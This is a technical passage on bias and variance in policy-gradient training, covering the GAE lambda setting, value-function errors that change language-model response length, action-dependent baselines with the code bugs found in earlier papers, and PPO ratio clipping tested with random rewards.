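These later coefficients are all zero only when $\lambda = 1$, in which case the estimate is the return minus $V(s_t)$ and $V$ is purely a baseline. For any smaller $\lambda$, changing $V$ can change the expected update. Schulman and colleagues point out that the update is still right on average if $V$ is exact, because its predictions then equal the average of the rewards they replace. But Tucker and colleagues note that $V$ is never exact in practice.

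### An action that ends the episode

Suppose that in some state the policy can either stop, which ends the episode, or go on to another state. If we raise $V$ by a constant $c$ in every state except the terminal one, where it stays at zero, the one-step advantage estimate for stopping, $r - V(s)$, changes by $-c$. The estimate for going on, $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, changes by only $\gamma c - c = -(1-\gamma)c$, which is small compared with $c$ when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

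Let both actions have probability 0.5, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 1$. For the logit of stopping, the scores are 0.5 for stopping and −0.5 for going on, so the expected update changes by

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times (-0.5) \times (-0.01) = -0.2475.$$

This has almost the same effect as a one-point penalty for stopping, although no reward has changed. At $\lambda = 1$ both advantages change by $-1$, so the two contributions are $-0.25$ and $+0.25$, which cancel.

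For values of $\lambda$ in between, the effect depends on how long the episode would have continued. Take $\gamma = 1$, as is usual for language models, and suppose that going on leads through $n$ more states before the end. The later coefficients add up to $1 - \lambda^n$, so the advantage of going on changes by $-c\lambda^n$. If $p$ is the probability of stopping, the expected update shifts by

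$$-p(1-p)\,c\,(1 - \lambda^n).$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, ten more states give 40% of the one-step shift, and a hundred give 99.4%. In a long episode, a $\lambda$ close to 1 can therefore produce almost the same shift as $\lambda = 0$. A language model stops by emitting the token that ends the response, and a response may be thousands of tokens long. A value function that is uniformly too high makes responses longer, and one that is too low makes them shorter.

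### The choice of λ for simulated robots

Schulman and colleagues considered bias more dangerous than noise because it can make training settle on a policy that is not even locally optimal, however much data there is. They still accepted some bias because it is hard to separate one action's effect on the full return from the effects of all the other actions.

They tested the choice of $\lambda$ on simulated control tasks. When the policy had to balance a pole on a cart, it learned fastest with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.98, averaged over 21 runs. For a two-legged walking robot, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99, averaged over nine runs. For a robot that had to stand up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. With $\lambda = 0$, the bias was excessive and performance was poor.

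These tasks gave a reward at every step, and their episodes lasted at most 2,000 steps. A default of $\lambda = 0.95$ carried over to programs for training language models, where the only reward usually comes at the end.

### Value errors and the length of responses

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter language model to reason at length before answering. With standard settings, the model's responses soon became much shorter, and it answered only 5.6% of problems correctly on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

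They traced the collapse to initializing the value function from a reward model, which had been trained to score only complete responses and gave low scores to unfinished ones. Predicted values therefore rose along each response, and early tokens received advantages that were too high. This explanation is incomplete, because an excess shared by every possible token at a position acts as a baseline and has no effect on average. The harm must come from differences between tokens at the same position. Bootstrapping creates such differences. If text that looks nearly finished gets a higher value, a token that brings the response closer to its end gets a higher advantage.

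Yuan and colleagues first trained the value function on responses from a fixed policy until it predicted the final rewards well. They also used separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages and the value function's training targets. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is the final reward. With a smaller $\lambda$, the target includes the value function's own earlier predictions, and the final reward has little effect on the targets for early tokens. Together, the two changes raised accuracy to 41.9%.

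An arbitrary value function $V$ can go into the policy's advantages without adding bias only when the policy's $\lambda$ is 1. They wrongly extend this to every $\lambda$ in their mathematical justification. Their derivation correctly drops $V(s_t)$, but the values of later states remain in the formula.

Errors in the other direction can make responses longer. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on four problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. When every response earns the same reward, all policies are equally good and the true gradient is zero. Yet the responses grew longer as the training loss fell.

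Fatemi and colleagues prove that for $\lambda < 1$ the loss tends to be lower for long responses when rewards are negative, and for short ones when they are positive. Their theorem assumes that the reward minus the last predicted value has the same sign as the reward. Here that means the prediction is above −0.5, which is an overestimate. The example with stopping has an effect in the same direction. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because their loss is also averaged over the tokens of each response, which by itself weakens the penalty on long failures.

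### Conflicting results on λ = 1

Several groups concluded that language models need $\lambda = 1$. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when $\lambda$ was 0.95 but nearly matched it when $\lambda$ was 1. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), plain PPO with $\lambda = 1$ was enough to increase both response length and benchmark scores.

Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. They varied only the policy's $\lambda$, using a pretrained value function that always learned from the final reward. Accuracy on AIME was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1.

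The quality of the value function probably explains much of the disagreement. The bias at a given $\lambda$ depends on the errors in $V$, so a setting that ruins training with a bad value function can help with a good one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, one run with $\lambda = 0.95$ reached 5.6% and another with the same $\lambda$ reached 41.3%.

### Matching λ to the length of the response

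A fixed $\lambda$ also treats short and long responses very differently. At 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of only about 0.006. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, therefore set

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

for the policy, where $l$ is the length of the response and $\alpha$ a constant. Their full method scored 60 on AIME 2024. It scored 45 without this rule, 33 without the separate $\lambda$ for the value function, and 11 without pretraining the value function.

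An exact $V$ gives the right update when $\lambda$ is fixed in advance, but this rule makes $\lambda$ depend on tokens not yet sampled. If wrong answers tend to be longer, $\lambda$ is correlated with the outcome, and the update can be biased even with an exact $V$.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) adopt the same rule with larger constants. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) instead tries a fixed $\lambda$ chosen for a maximum response length of 8,192 tokens. The table applies each setting to a response of that length. The last column gives the weight of the final reward in the first token's advantage, and predicted values make up the rest.

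| Source | Setting | λ at 8,192 tokens | Weight of the final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | fixed | 0.95 | below 10⁻¹⁸⁰ |
| Yue and colleagues | α = 0.05 | 0.9976 | 0.000000002 |
| Qi and colleagues | α = 0.4 | 0.9997 | 0.08 |
| Venkatraman and colleagues | fixed | 0.999888 | 0.40 |
| Hou and colleagues | α = 1.5 | 0.99992 | 0.51 |

In the first two rows, the updates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the value function's predictions. This fits the large drop in performance that Yue and colleagues saw when they did not pretrain the value function.

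Hou and colleagues, whose method helped to train the open model GLM-5.2, updated the value function twice for every policy update so that it could keep up with the changing policy. With only one update, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.0% on AIME 2025 and from 74.8% to 69.8% on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems. A better value function reduces both noise and bias, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

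### Accepting the bias knowingly

The usual defense of $\lambda < 1$ is that it reduces variance enough to justify the bias. The expected squared error of a gradient estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. When an unbiased estimate has large variance, a lower-variance estimate with a small bias will typically be closer to the true gradient.

Venkatraman and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They ran their main experiments at $\lambda = 1$, where a bad value function adds only noise. That noise can still hurt performance, and on Sudoku puzzles their ordinary value function did worse than a simple group mean. In a separate test on a mixture of reasoning tasks, reward rose clearly when they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.999888. At the lower setting, predictions made up about 60% of the weight in the first token's advantage. The test used a four-billion-parameter model with two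 runs per setting, and it measured reward only during training.

Knowingly accepting a bias requires some idea of its size, which $\lambda$ alone doesn't provide. The usual check, how well the value function fits its targets, can be misleading. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. With a variant of PPO that has a different clipping rule, training was stable at $\lambda = 1$ and unstable at 0.99. At 0.99 the value function seemed to fit its targets almost perfectly, but those targets contained its own earlier predictions.

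Qi and colleagues made $\lambda = 0.99$ usable with two changes to the value function. They limited its output to between 0 and 1, because the rewards were 0 or 1 and it had been predicting values outside that range. They also trained it on the final reward alone. After further changes to the method, they compared three settings for the policy. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, declined after an early peak. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy did not decline in this way, but training was slower. The length-dependent rule with $\alpha = 0.4$ gave the best compromise.

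## Baselines that depend on the action, and the 2018 check of their code

Bootstrapping brings information about the action into the advantage through the next state. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups deliberately made the baseline depend on the action. A function $b(s,a)$ can predict the return of each action separately, so it can cancel more noise than a function of the state alone. Subtracting it changes the expected update, so their methods add a second term to undo the change.

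### The correction term

In the two-action example, A has probability 0.8 and earns 1, B earns 0, and the correct expected update is 0.16. Suppose a baseline predicts 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, which is close to the truth. The advantages are then 0.1 after A and −0.1 after B, and the expected update is

$$0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.1) \times (-0.8) = 0.032.$$

The good predictions have removed four fifths of the update. For any baseline, the remaining update is $0.16 \times \big(1 - (b(A) - b(B))\big)$, which depends only on the difference between the two predictions. If the baseline predicts too large a difference, such as 1.5 for A and 0 for B, the update becomes −0.08 and training favors the worse action.

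The missing part is the average of the baseline times the score, which equals the gradient of the baseline's average under the policy. Adding it back gives the corrected estimator:

$$\hat g = \big(\hat A - b(s,a)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s,a')\big].$$

The gradient in the second term holds $b$ fixed and differentiates only the action probabilities. In the example it is $0.16 \times 0.8 = 0.128$, which brings the total back to 0.16. The update is now 0.148 after A and 0.208 after B. Its standard deviation is 0.024, a tenth of the standard deviation with the average reward as the baseline.

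The correction needs no new data, because the program can evaluate both the policy and the baseline for actions it never tried. With a few discrete actions, the correction is a short sum. A robot's actions are usually continuous, so the sum becomes an integral, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle that integral.

One kind of action-dependent baseline needs no correction. If the policy chooses the parts of an action, such as the forces at different joints, independently given the state, the baseline for one part may depend on the other parts. The other parts then carry no information about that one, so the original proof still works. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) uses baselines of this type.

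### Four methods for continuous actions

In *Q-Prop*, Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network $Q_w(s,a)$ on old and new data to estimate the return of each action. Their baseline was a linear approximation to this network around the policy's mean action $\mu_\theta(s)$. The average of a linear function is its value at the mean, so the correction is the slope of $Q_w$ at the mean action times the gradient of $\mu_\theta(s)$. They wrote that Q-Prop can reduce variance "without adding bias".

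Q-Prop was compared with TRPO on simulated robots. On Humanoid, a human-shaped robot learning to walk, Q-Prop reached a return of 2,500 after 14,750 episodes, while TRPO's best return in 30,000 episodes was 918. On a two-legged walker, Q-Prop needed 3,685 episodes to reach the target return and TRPO needed 18,875. On a one-legged hopper, the two were about equal.

Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2017), in *Interpolated Policy Gradient*, then explicitly accepted some bias. They weighted the first term of the corrected estimator by $1 - \nu$ and left the second term unchanged. With $\nu = 0$ and fresh data this is Q-Prop, and with $\nu = 1$ the policy learns only from the network's predictions. They proved limits on the bias, and in most of their experiments a mixture worked best.

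Stein control variates allow the baseline to be any smooth function of the action. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Action-Dependent Control Variates for Policy Optimization via Stein's Identity*, write the action as $a = f_\theta(s, \xi)$, where $\xi$ is random noise whose distribution does not depend on $\theta$. They then estimate the correction by averaging $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s,\xi)\,\nabla_a b(s,a)$ over samples. Over three random seeds, their best version with PPO on Humanoid reached an average reward of 3,847, compared with 2,207 for the usual value function.

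LAX, from *Backpropagation through the Void* (2017), estimates the correction in a similar way and trains the baseline directly to minimize the variance of the gradient estimate. A companion method, RELAX, handles discrete actions.

All of these methods except interpolation with $\nu > 0$ were supposed to reduce noise without changing the expected update. If they worked as intended, a programmer could add an action-dependent baseline to any policy-gradient algorithm without risk to what the policy learns.

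### Three sources of noise

Tucker and colleagues set out in 2018 to measure how much noise an action-dependent baseline can remove. Gu, Ghahramani, Turner and Levine, who had developed Q-Prop, also took part in this check. It starts from the fact that a gradient estimate is random for three reasons: the program visits only some states, tries one action in each, and sees only one of the many ways the episode could continue. The variance splits accordingly:

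$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\tau}(\hat A\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta)\big]}_{\Sigma_\tau:\ \text{continuation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a}\big((\bar A(s,a) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big)\big]}_{\Sigma_a:\ \text{action}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}_{a}[\bar A(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta]\big)}_{\Sigma_s:\ \text{state}}.$$

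Here $\tau$ is everything that happens after the action, and $\bar A(s,a)$ is the average of $\hat A$ over $\tau$. The baseline appears only in $\Sigma_a$, so it does not affect the other two terms. The ideal action-dependent baseline equals $\bar A(s,a)$ and reduces $\Sigma_a$ to zero. Compared with a state-dependent baseline, it therefore reduces the variance by at most the $\Sigma_a$ that remains under that baseline.

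The two-action example shows how small this can be. With the average reward as the baseline, $\Sigma_a$ is $0.24^2 = 0.0576$. If later events add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the return, $\Sigma_\tau$ is 0.16, and a perfect action-dependent baseline removes 26% of the variance. If the standard deviation is 3, $\Sigma_\tau$ is 1.44, and the baseline removes less than 4%.

Tucker and colleagues measured the terms on three tasks. The first was steering a point in a plane for 100 steps, which is simple enough that they could calculate most of the quantities exactly. The others were Humanoid and HalfCheetah, a running robot, with policies at various stages of TRPO training. For these two, they sampled extra actions and continuations from the same state to separate the noise due to the action from the noise due to what happens afterward.

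On the point task, an ordinary value function already removed most of $\Sigma_a$, and the remainder was much smaller than $\Sigma_\tau$. The same was true on the robot tasks when $\hat A$ used the full discounted return. Generalized advantage estimation shrinks $\Sigma_\tau$ by replacing distant rewards with predictions, and there a perfect action-dependent baseline would have noticeably reduced the variance. But baselines have to be learned, and the learned action-dependent baselines left about as much variance as the learned state-dependent ones. Both left far more than the perfect versions, so the error in learning a baseline mattered more than whether it depended on the action.

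### Errors in the published code

These measurements were hard to reconcile with the large gains reported in the earlier papers, so Tucker and colleagues read the papers' code.

#### Q-Prop: dividing one term and not the other

Many programs divide advantages by their standard deviation in the batch to keep the size of the updates steady. The Q-Prop code did this to the first term of the estimator but left the correction alone:

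$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma}\big(\hat A - b(s,a) - \hat\mu\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s,a')\big],$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\hat A - b(s,a)$ in the batch. Relative to the first term, the correction now counts $\hat\sigma$ times as much as it should. If the baseline is exact, this does no harm on average, because the first term averages to zero and the correction is the whole gradient. If the baseline is wrong, the first term no longer has enough weight to repair the error.

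In the two-action example, a baseline could predict A's reward for B and B's reward for A. With a very large batch, the terms would then be as follows.

| Rewards of A and B | First term | Correction | Correct sum | $\hat\sigma$ | Sum with only the first term divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.32 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 10 and 0 | 3.2 | −1.6 | 1.6 | 8 | −1.2 |

Multiplying all rewards by ten should change only the scale, but here it reverses the update. If the program divides both terms, the sum is 0.2 in both rows.

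Tucker and colleagues compared the original code, a repaired version that divided both terms, and TRPO, using ten random seeds and batches of 5,000 steps. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the repaired version did about as well as TRPO, and the original outperformed both. On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole with two discrete actions, they found almost no difference.

The accident effectively turned Q-Prop into an interpolated policy gradient. The factor of $1/\hat\sigma$ on the first term acts as the weight $1 - \nu$, so $\hat\sigma = 8$ corresponds to $\nu = 0.875$. The code adjusted this weight automatically, so the bias increased whenever the first term became noisier. The interpolated policy gradient code had the same flaw, so even $\nu = 0$, which should have been unbiased, was biased.

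The repaired version may still have a small bias. It kept a feature called conservative Q-Prop, which switches the baseline off when the baseline's prediction and the observed advantage have opposite signs. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the check uses the single sampled action. The switch therefore depends on the action, and the correction no longer cancels the baseline exactly.

#### Stein control variates: fitting on the current batch

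The Stein code fitted its baseline to the current batch before using it. Liu and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that this biases the update. They also tried fitting the baseline to earlier batches on two tasks. This did not improve the results, so they concluded that the bias was harmless, without considering that it might be helping.

Tucker and colleagues ran the code with the policy update moved before the baseline fit, using five seeds and batches of 10,000 steps. With this change, the action-dependent baseline performed no better than a state-dependent one. The original, biased order gave the best results on Humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah. They also tried keeping the biased order and estimating the correction from a freshly drawn action. This should have reduced the noise, but performance fell. They attribute the drop to a baseline fitted too closely to the batch.

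#### Reductions of six orders of magnitude

Liu and colleagues had also measured the variance directly, using baselines fitted to separate data. In some cases it was a millionth of the variance with the usual value function. The wrong order in the code did not affect this measurement. Tucker and colleagues traced the large difference to the value function, which the code had not trained enough.

With an exact value function, the advantages from generalized advantage estimation average to zero in every state, so programmers usually subtract no further baseline. When the value function is poor, all the advantages in a state share a large error. An action-dependent baseline removes this error, but so can a second state-dependent baseline. When Tucker and colleagues added a second state-dependent baseline to the Stein code, it reduced the variance by a comparable amount. *Probabilistic Inference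 and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) still repeats the claim that the action-dependent baseline substantially reduces variance.

#### LAX: measuring the wrong estimator

The LAX code for continuous control had two errors. It computed the variance of an estimator that neither LAX nor its competitor used, and it used different advantage estimates for the two methods. After both errors were fixed, LAX showed no improvement over a state-dependent baseline on the one task tested, balancing a pendulum. The other experiments in *Backpropagation through the Void* used separate code without these errors. Tucker and colleagues could not check the factorized baselines because the code for those baselines was not yet public.

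### Bias that looks like variance reduction

The programs in the Q-Prop and Stein papers did learn faster, but the papers' explanation for the gains was wrong. Both programs made the expected update less accurate in exchange for less noise, which helped overall on Humanoid. If the original explanation were right, the same gain could be expected on any task at no risk, but training was unstable on HalfCheetah.

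Less noise and a helpful bias both make a learning curve rise faster, so we can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right. To find out, we have to remove the bias and run the program again, with a well-trained state-dependent baseline for comparison. None of the original papers reported such a test for its main result.

Tucker and colleagues also tried to reduce the largest error they had found, the one in the value function. Episodes on these benchmarks end after a fixed number of steps, at most 1,000, but the usual value function sees only the robot's state and not the time left. They therefore gave it two outputs, a predicted reward per step $\hat r(s)$ and an offset $\hat V'(s)$, and combined them as

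$$\hat V(s_t) = \hat V'(s_t) + \hat r(s_t)\,\sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}.$$

The sum runs up to $T$, the last step an episode can reach, so it shrinks as the episode nears that step. On three robots, TRPO with this value function beat TRPO with an additional baseline of either kind. The paper presents this as variance reduction without bias, but the comparison used generalized advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0.95$. At that setting the value function also enters the return, so a better one reduces bias as well. A second test gives cleaner evidence because it used full discounted returns, with the value function only as a baseline. The new form still compared well with the standard one.

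Their conclusions about variance hold for the tasks they measured. They expected action-dependent baselines to do better in tasks where a single action can decide the outcome, such as walking along the edge of a cliff.

### Later uses, including language models

*Off-OAB* (2024) uses an action-dependent baseline with data from a different sampler, and reports lower gradient variance than with a state-dependent baseline on three simulated robots. Language models are a more favorable case for action-dependent baselines in two respects. Tokens are discrete, so a program can compute the correction exactly by summing over the vocabulary. The current state and the chosen token also fully determine the next state, so all the randomness in a response comes from sampling tokens.

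Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, make use of the second property. They train a separate model, the critic, to estimate the value $\hat V$ of the prompt and the advantage $\hat A$ of every token. For the first token, with $G$ as the reward of the whole response, their estimator is

$$\hat g = \Big(G - \hat V(s_0) - \sum_{t \ge 0} \hat A(s_t, a_t)\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_0 \mid s_0) + \sum_a \hat A(s_0, a)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s_0),$$

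and later tokens work the same way. The sum inside the brackets includes the advantages of tokens that come after $a_0$. The critic's outputs are constrained so that the advantages in each state average to zero under the policy. Subtracting a later token's advantage therefore doesn't change the expected update for $a_0$, and only the advantage of $a_0$ itself needs a correction. The baselines that Tucker and colleagues studied could not touch $\Sigma_\tau$, the noise from the continuation. This one can, because the continuation consists of tokens whose advantages the critic also estimates.

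Pan and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter critic. At the first update, a value baseline reduced the variance by about 30% compared with no baseline. Adding the token advantages reduced it further for the smallest and largest models, but not for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the critic made extreme errors on a few states.

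After 100 updates, the models correctly answered 53.2%, 68.8% and 78.5% of MATH500 benchmark problems. Dr. GRPO reached 47.4%, 67.1% and 80.3% with about 6,000 smaller updates and twice as many newly generated responses. However, the critic had already been trained on 8.2 million stored responses, some of them from larger models. No training run used a value baseline alone, so the results don't show how much the action-dependent part contributed.

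Pan and colleagues compared their method with a deliberately biased one, which used the critic's advantages directly and ignored the observed reward in the policy update. The biased version learned faster at first, so a short experiment would have favored it, but it then slowed down while the unbiased version kept improving.

Zhao, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-box Feedback*, study tasks in which a single action matters much more. In one, a language model fills four slots with tools for a second AI agent, which then attempts a task. Only one to three of the 256 possible configurations succeed, so one wrong choice usually means failure. On this task, an action-dependent baseline gave lower variance than a state-dependent one throughout training, and the model learned faster. Zhao and colleagues calculated the state-dependent baseline by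 averaging the action-dependent one, so a badly fitted value function cannot explain the difference.

They also show that even an exact $Q(s,a)$ is not always the best baseline. Suppose a policy with a single parameter makes two yes-or-no choices, each with probability 0.5, and the outcome is 1 only if both are yes. With the exact $Q$ for each choice, the corrected gradient estimate is 5/8 when both are yes and 1/8 otherwise. It averages to the correct 1/4 but is still noisy. Each $Q$ minimizes the noise in its own choice's term, but the update is the sum of both terms. Their errors can reinforce each other when the choices share parameters.

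In this example, raising the first baseline by 1/4, and the second by 1/2 whenever the first choice was yes, makes the estimate exactly 1/4 every time. Neither addition depends on the choice whose baseline it changes, so an ordinary state-dependent baseline removes the noise that the exact $Q$ left behind. For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues derive a more general correction that accounts for the shared parameters. It reduced the variance further in the tool task and sped up learning in all three tasks they tried, though only slightly in the factory-scheduling task. The learned baselines helped little when the stored data contained almost no successful attempts.

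## Ratio clipping in PPO and the tests with random rewards (2017–2026)

In PPO (proximal policy optimization), even a baseline that depends only on the state can change the expected update. PPO's clipping gives some samples zero gradient, depending partly on the sign of the advantage. Changing the baseline can flip that sign, which can change which samples the policy learns from. GRPO, which is often used to train language models, has the same clipping rule, so most of the evidence about the rule's effects now comes from those models.

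### The clipped objective

REINFORCE uses each batch of samples for a single gradient step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several steps on the same batch and so get more out of the data. After the first step, the training is off-policy, so each sample needs its importance ratio $w = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the sampler. Unmodified ratios would preserve the invariance, but repeated steps could then carry the learner very far from the sampler. PPO therefore maximizes

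$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(w A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)\big].$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, and the clip function moves any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ to the nearest end of that range. A common choice is $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that the expression inside the average equals $\min(wA,\ A + \varepsilon\lvert A\rvert)$. Each sample's contribution to the objective is therefore capped at $A + \varepsilon\lvert A\rvert$, and a sample beyond the cap has no gradient.

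| Advantage | Importance ratio | Gradient from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up to $1+\varepsilon$ | $wA\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ |
| Positive | Above $1+\varepsilon$ | 0 |
| Negative | $1-\varepsilon$ or more | $wA\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ |
| Negative | Below $1-\varepsilon$ | 0 |

PPO raises the probability of an action with a positive advantage, but the sample stops contributing a gradient once the action is more than 20% more probable than it was under the sampler. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.5, the learner has moved the wrong way, and the sample keeps its full gradient. For a negative advantage, the sample loses its gradient once the ratio falls below 0.8 and keeps it if the ratio rises. Liu points out that the ratio can still leave the clipping range, because clipping removes only that sample's gradient and gradients from other samples can still move the ratio.

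Schulman and colleagues compared the objective with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without clipping. The unclipped average was negative because that version did far worse than a random policy on one of the robots.

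### How the baseline decides which samples count

In the two-action example, A earns 1 and B earns 0. Suppose the sampler picked them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner has moved to 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are $0.8/0.6 = 1.33$ for A and $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$ for B, both outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Without clipping, A contributes $0.6 \times 1.33 \times (1-b) \times 0.2 = 0.16(1-b)$ to the expected update and B contributes $0.4 \times 0.5 \times (-b) \times (-0.8) = 0.16b$, so the sum is 0.16 for every baseline $b$.

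With clipping, A's samples keep their gradient only if their advantage $1-b$ is negative, and B's samples only if their advantage $-b$ is positive.

| Baseline | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Samples with a gradient | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 | B | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | None | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | A | −0.16 |

For any $b$ from 0 to 1, the expected update is zero. This is the intended effect of clipping, because the learner has already moved far enough toward A. The expected update is $0.16b$ for negative $b$ and $0.16(1-b)$ for $b$ above 1. Both are negative, so a baseline outside the range from 0 to 1 makes the better action less probable.

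An ordinary baseline also changes the expected update when only one ratio is outside the clipping range. Suppose the learner now gives A probability 0.7 and B probability 0.3. A's ratio is 1.17, which is inside the range, and B's is 0.75, which is outside. Without clipping, the expected update is 0.21. With clipping and a baseline of 0 or more, B contributes nothing and the expected update is $0.21(1-b)$. This is 0.21 without a baseline and 0.084 when the baseline is the sampler's average reward of 0.6.

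Write $C_b$ for the set of samples that lose their gradient when the baseline is $b$. The clipped expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(r-b)\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a \in C_b\}\; w(r-b)\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big].$$

The first term is the same for every baseline. The second term removes some actions from the average, so the scores of the remaining actions may not cancel. Liu reaches the same conclusion by solving for the policy that maximizes PPO's objective with an added penalty for moving away from the sampler. Adding a constant to every advantage generally changes that policy.

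An extreme case appears in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026), where every sample has an advantage of 1 and there are no rewards at all. Without clipping, the objective in each state is the sum of the learner's probabilities, which is always 1 and has no gradient. With clipping it becomes

$$\sum_a \min\big(\pi_\theta(a \mid s),\ (1+\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\big).$$

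If every action has an advantage of 1, PPO's expected clipped objective falls below 1 as soon as one action's probability exceeds its upper limit. The gradient then pulls the policy being trained back toward the policy that generated the samples. Without clipping, this constant advantage would have no effect on the expected gradient.

These calculations treat the current policy as fixed. On a second pass through the same samples, the policy depends on those samples, so the baseline's contribution to the expected update is no longer exactly zero, even without clipping. As with baselines fitted to their own batch, the influence of any one sample shrinks as the batch grows.

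### The first gradient step and the later ones

On fresh data, the learner and the sampler are the same policy, so every ratio is 1 and clipping changes neither the samples' gradients nor the expected update. A program that takes only one gradient step per batch therefore never clips. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that clipping can be enabled without taking effect, provided the program computes the learner's and the sampler's probabilities in the same way.

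Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, bound the error of the later steps. If rewards and scores are bounded and the scores change smoothly with the parameters, then

$$\big\lvert \nabla J(\theta) - g_{\text{clip}}(\theta, \theta_{\text{old}}) \big\rvert \le R\,\lvert \theta - \theta_{\text{old}} \rvert,$$

where $g_{\text{clip}}$ is the average clipped gradient and $R$ is a constant that depends on the task and the policy. The error is zero at the first step and grows at most in proportion to the distance from the sampler. The bound also covers two other approximations in PPO: it ignores how the changed policy alters the states visited, and it keeps using the sampler's advantages. Döring and colleagues analyze a simpler clipping rule that ignores the sign of the advantage, so the bound does not apply directly to PPO's own rule.

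They also analyze batch reuse with exact gradients, and bound how far training remains from a point with zero gradient. The bound has one part that shrinks as the total number of steps grows, and another that is zero with one step per batch and grows roughly with the square of the number of steps per batch. Taking more steps on the same data can thus speed up training, but only if each step is small enough.

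### Random rewards as a test

Suppose a program ignores a model's answers and gives each one a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss. All policies then earn the same average reward, so the true gradient is zero. The coin toss acts like one of the random baselines that Williams allowed, so training on these rewards is training on a baseline alone. If the policy moves in some direction on average, the algorithm has broken the rule that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged.

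Random rewards are especially useful for testing the effect of clipping. When each reward is a coin toss, GRPO's group mean and standard deviation depend only on the tosses, so the advantage is independent of the response and averages zero. If training goes through the data once, clipping is the main part of GRPO's objective that can still shift the average gradient.

The direction of the shift depends on two opposing effects. The upper limit favors actions that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never exceed this limit, because its ratio cannot be more than $1/0.9 = 1.11$, while a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it when its probability rises to 0.012. The lower limit protects unlikely actions, because the token that started at 0.01 stops losing probability once it falls below 0.008.

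The two-action example shows how the baseline shifts the balance. Suppose the sampler picks A with probability 0.8, and every sample earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The program splits the batch in two. The random rewards in the first half move the logit by 0.4, with equal chances of moving it toward A or B. In either case, A's ratio is still within the clipping range on the second half, but B's is not.

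| First move | Ratio of B | Samples that lose their gradient | Expected second update, $0 \le b \le 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward A | 0.72 | B with reward 0 | $-0.061\,b$ |
| Toward B | 1.36 | B with reward 1 | $+0.099\,(1-b)$ |

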